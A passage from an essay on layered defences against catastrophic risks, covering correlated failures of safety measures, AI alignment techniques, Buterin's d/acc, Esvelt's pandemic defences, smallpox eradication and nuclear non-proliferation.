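The shared cause makes total failure twenty-one times as likely. Making one layer ten times as reliable in ordinary conditions barely reduces that risk. Protecting the same layer from the shared cause cuts the risk of total failure by a factor of seven, even if the layer still fails 10 per cent of the time for other reasons. So once the layers are reasonably good, making them less dependent on one another usually helps more than perfecting any one of them.

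Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and 10 per cent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then check seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in the systems' capabilities and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical, so it could not measure how often the techniques would fail together. Even so, they seem right to advise that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons.

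Nuclear engineers have more direct experience of shared failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* reports that these failures contribute significantly to reactor safety systems being unavailable. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled almost all of the plant's emergency generators. When a component fails, plant operators often test its backup and, if it passes, argue that the fault was isolated. The Commission doesn't accept this as proof, because the same poor maintenance or bad design could still affect the backup later.

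Defences are even less likely to fail independently when somebody is trying to cause the catastrophe. A terrorist may choose a pathogen because it spreads without symptoms, which would hinder both detection and containment. A severe pandemic would also keep nurses, vaccine makers and lorry drivers at home at the same time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken many defences "risk factors", and give bad global governance as an example. They think reducing risk factors may be more valuable than working on specific threats, but leave the question open.

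An extra layer of defence can also add danger. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that posting more guards at American nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms: a new guard might defeat the whole system from inside, guards might shirk because they rely on one another, and managers who feel well protected might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping thieves, a site with ten guards has a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one who would, and a site with a hundred has a 9.5 per cent chance. A site may still need extra guards, but they make it safer only if they reduce the danger from outsiders by more than they increase the danger from insiders.

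### Building the defence before the weapon

A new defence is of little use if it arrives long after the weapon. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen quotes his argument that this could matter even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of the inventions could still be changed.

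Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a good defence in twenty, and that the risk of catastrophe in between is 1 per cent a year. The total risk is then 9.6 per cent. If governments can delay the technology by five years and bring the defence forward by three, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to 2 per cent, without anyone having to suppress the technology permanently.

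However, private companies have little reason to develop such defences. Nielsen points out that safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it. He suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on other people, possibly including AI. Officials would also need to know which inventions are protective. A map of technology like the one Ćirković proposes might help, though many inventions would be useful for both attack and defence.

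Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned a similar idea into a political programme. In *d/acc* (2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", he calls for technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other because free societies can flourish when defence is easy, whereas people are likely to end up ruled by whoever is strongest when attack is easy. He also argues that central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. His examples include the World Health Organization, which was slow to acknowledge that covid-19 spreads through the air, and the government-funded research that may have caused the pandemic, although the pandemic's origin remains disputed.

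Buterin illustrates the programme with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already common, and pocket devices can detect the virus in a room. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away within two months. Even if those 60 per cent passed the virus to nobody, the outbreak would shrink only if each case would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 others on average. The filters would therefore have to reduce transmission substantially first, which means people would have to install them before they knew they needed them.

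Buterin is most persuaded by the objection that advanced AI may arrive too soon for anyone to build such defences. His first answer is to make people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If that proves too weak, he would like governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a weekly authorisation. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so the three bodies could not use them to shut down only the chips of one country or company.

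Buterin proposes cutting computing power by 90 to 99 per cent rather than completely, so that governments can leave consumer laptops alone and avoid forcing small countries to comply. But he says that armed forces are the most likely cause of a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and that governments usually exempt them from safety rules. A pause that cut computing power by 99 per cent but exempted armed forces could therefore leave the most dangerous 1 per cent in use.

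### Delay, detect, defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) applies layered defence to engineered pandemics. He estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could assemble a virus from published instructions. In his view, they could not yet start a new pandemic because nobody had identified a virus that would credibly cause one. If researchers identified several such viruses and published their genomes, one person might release all of them in different airports. He considers such an attack unlikely but thinks the world cannot tolerate even a small chance of it.

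"Delay" means keeping the dangerous knowledge and materials scarce. Esvelt proposes a treaty against experiments that would identify pandemic viruses, much as countries have agreed not to test nuclear weapons, and a requirement that laboratories insure themselves against catastrophic accidents. He expects universal screening of DNA orders to reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If that left 300 capable people instead of 30,000, the median survival time in Sotos's model would rise from 23 years to 2,300, assuming a one-in-a-million yearly chance for each person. But Esvelt doesn't expect scarcity to last, because he says advances from leading laboratories have typically reached undergraduates within five years and school students within twelve or thirteen.

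"Detect" means sequencing all the genetic material in samples and looking for anything spreading exponentially, so that the system can find a pathogen nobody has seen before. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists later studies of how to do this with wastewater and indoor air. Hardly anyone would object to this form of mass surveillance, because testing a whole city's sewage provides information about its population but very little about any one resident.

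The "Defend" measures have to work without waiting for a vaccine. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of covid-19 infected half of Europe within a hundred days of first being sequenced. Even a vaccine ready in a hundred days would be much too late for a virus that somebody released in several airports. He wants governments to stockpile comfortable, reliable respirators for everyone who keeps food, water, power, health care and policing going. He also wants lamps installed in buildings that emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength that appears to be harmless to people. These lamps can remove more than 90 per cent of the pathogens in the air and on surfaces within seconds.

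These measures have to work together. Suppose that each case of a new disease infects four others, that half of these infections happen in rooms with lamps, and that the lamps prevent 90 per cent of them. Each case then infects 2.2 people, and the epidemic keeps growing. If respirators and staying at home also prevent 70 per cent of the infections elsewhere, the number falls to 0.8 and the epidemic dies out.

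Esvelt says the defences must prevent "nearly all infections", so his plan still requires near-total protection. It applies that requirement to infections instead of people's intentions, which threatens liberty far less. Its weakness is that almost none of the equipment exists on the necessary scale. He says it would cost a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets. The equipment would also help against natural epidemics, so a government could justify much of the spending without accepting his estimate of the danger.

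### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for defences of this kind. Non-proliferation policies try to limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such limits to weaken. They prefer resilience, which they define as acting beforehand so that society can limit the damage from whatever goes wrong, including things nobody predicted.

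They would place many of the defences outside the AI systems. A model that helps write an email usually cannot tell whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, but an email provider can filter suspicious messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Computer security offers some support for this view. Hackers have used automated tools to find flaws in software for decades, and companies have often become safer by using the same tools first. If only a few firms had such tools, a single theft could defeat the safeguards everyone else relied on. Layered defence is ineffective against this kind of shared failure.

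Barnett and Scher would reply that resilience works only if people survive the first failure and have some means of defence. They doubt that people would survive a first failure with superintelligence. A software company can repair a flaw after an attack, but nobody knows how to remove mirror bacteria from the soil, and a city cannot be made resilient to a nuclear explosion in its centre. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, g is close to 100 per cent for such threats, so response adds almost no protection and nearly all of it has to come from prevention.

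This reply is correct, but it applies only to threats for which both warning and defence are lacking, and people can sometimes change that. A respiratory virus that would overwhelm a city today might fail to spread in one with good air filters. Governments also don't have to choose a single policy for every technology. They can ban mirror bacteria, keep the most dangerous viral genomes secret for as long as possible, and still let most people use AI to strengthen their own defences.

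### How smallpox ended without universal vaccination

Smallpox is a good test of partial control because it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century and then disappeared completely. If each case infects R₀ other people when nobody is immune, the disease dies out once the immune share of the population is greater than:

1 − 1/R₀

If each case would infect five others in a population without immunity, the herd immunity threshold is 80 per cent, because each case then infects only one other person on average. This threshold is real, unlike the supposed 99 per cent threshold for preventing attacks, but it is well below 100 per cent.

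In practice, vaccinating 80 per cent of the population was sometimes too little to stop smallpox. The disease persisted in parts of India where officials reported reaching that share, partly because the people they missed often lived close together. In 1964 a WHO expert committee concluded that countries should aim to vaccinate 100 per cent.

Vaccinating nearly everyone turned out to be unnecessary for stopping smallpox. In December 1966 the American epidemiologist William Foege faced an outbreak in eastern Nigeria without enough vaccine for everyone. His team looked for villages with cases and vaccinated the people around them. Smallpox stopped spreading in the region within months, though vaccinators had reached fewer than half of its people. Health workers then used the same method in other countries.

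A small extension of the formula explains why this worked. If a share v of the population is immune, and tracing contacts prevents a share t of the remaining infections, then each case infects:

R₀ × (1 − v) × (1 − t)

With R₀ at 5 and half the population immune, each case infects 2.5 people without tracing. Tracing that prevents 60 per cent of those infections brings the number down to one, and preventing more than that makes the outbreak shrink. Neither measure would be enough by itself. If each case infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak ends after about ten cases, so even a mediocre programme can stop an outbreak if it keeps the number below one.

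The final stage was much more intrusive than this suggests. To eradicate the disease, health workers had to find essentially every remaining chain of infection. In India, more than 100,000 of them repeatedly visited some 100 million homes. The historian Paul Greenough has documented cases in South Asia where vaccinators broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. But they were searching for a disease with a visible rash, and the search stopped once the disease was gone. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

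Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication. It had no animal host, people were rarely infectious before they looked ill, and a vaccine could protect them even a few days after exposure. Someone designing a pathogen could try to avoid all of these weaknesses. Eradication also removed a layer of protection, because countries stopped routine vaccination and most people alive today would have no immunity if smallpox returned. The last person to die of it, in 1978, worked in a building in Birmingham that also housed a smallpox laboratory.

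### From owning the atom to inspecting it

Nuclear weapons led almost immediately to a proposal for near-total prevention. In March 1946, two American groups published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. One was a committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and the other was a group of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the plan's main scientific author.

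The Acheson-Lilienthal report judged that inspection alone would be inadequate. If each country ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to discover when a government changed its mind. The report therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and operate the dangerous plants, while countries kept safer activities such as medical research. Any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would then be a violation, whatever its owner claimed it was for. This chokepoint strategy would have required close control of a few industries rather than of everyone's private life.

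The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A milder proposal would probably have failed too, since Stalin already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one. Even so, the episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes an obvious danger will make governments accept strong global control.

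The system that followed was closer to the one the report had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites that governments declare. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive equipment.

This partial regime worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but after North Korea's first test in 2006 only nine were known or believed to have them. South Africa had built six bombs and dismantled them. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs that could fight each other and twenty-five would form 300, although most of those pairs would never be enemies. The treaty was only part of the reason, because many countries had an ally's protection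 or didn't want a bomb.

Esvelt thinks international cooperation is the main reason no terrorist has obtained a nuclear device. This is plausible, because the nuclear material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, believed someone with the plutonium could make a crude bomb using little else that was hard to get. Buterin also counts non-proliferation as a success so far, but he thinks no strategy of slowing technology down can work forever.

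The regime has also failed in serious ways. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Iraq joined, but in the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal report had warned.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan found another way round export controls. He took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s, used them to help Pakistan build its bomb, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network ordered parts from companies in several countries, none of which needed to know the whole plan. In October 2003, American and allied officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Libya had received a bomb design but had not produced a significant amount of enriched uranium. Export controls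 had failed for years, but enriched uranium is hard to make, which gave intelligence agencies time to act.

### Why survival does not settle the question

Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons does not stop countries that already have them from using them by mistake. POGO's *More Nukes = More Chances For Mistakes* describes a night in 1983 when Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, reasoning that nobody would start a war with only five. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

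Safety measures have nearly caused accidents too. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 the bomber crashed nearby, carrying four hydrogen bombs. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it could have looked like the attack the crew was there to confirm or rule out.

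Sagan studied many such incidents and concluded that American nuclear forces were less safe during the Cold War than people knew, but safer than anyone should have expected (*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). A believer in layered defence can point out that a person or a device stopped the danger every time. A pessimist can answer that in the worst cases several layers had already failed and the last one held by luck.

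We can't work out the yearly risk of nuclear war just from the fact that there hasn't been one. The chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since the first Soviet test would have been 93 per cent if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent, 46 per cent if it was 1 per cent, and 10 per cent if it was 3 per cent. Someone who started out thinking 0.1 and 1 per cent were equally likely should now think 0.1 per cent is twice as likely as 1 per cent. But over another century, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent implies about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, while 1 per cent implies a 63 per cent chance.

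Counting near misses doesn't help much either, unless we know how close each one came to war. If there have been ten serious ones, the chance of getting through them all was 35 per cent if each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to war, and 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. The risk in each case depends on such things as what another officer would have done in Petrov's place, and what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.
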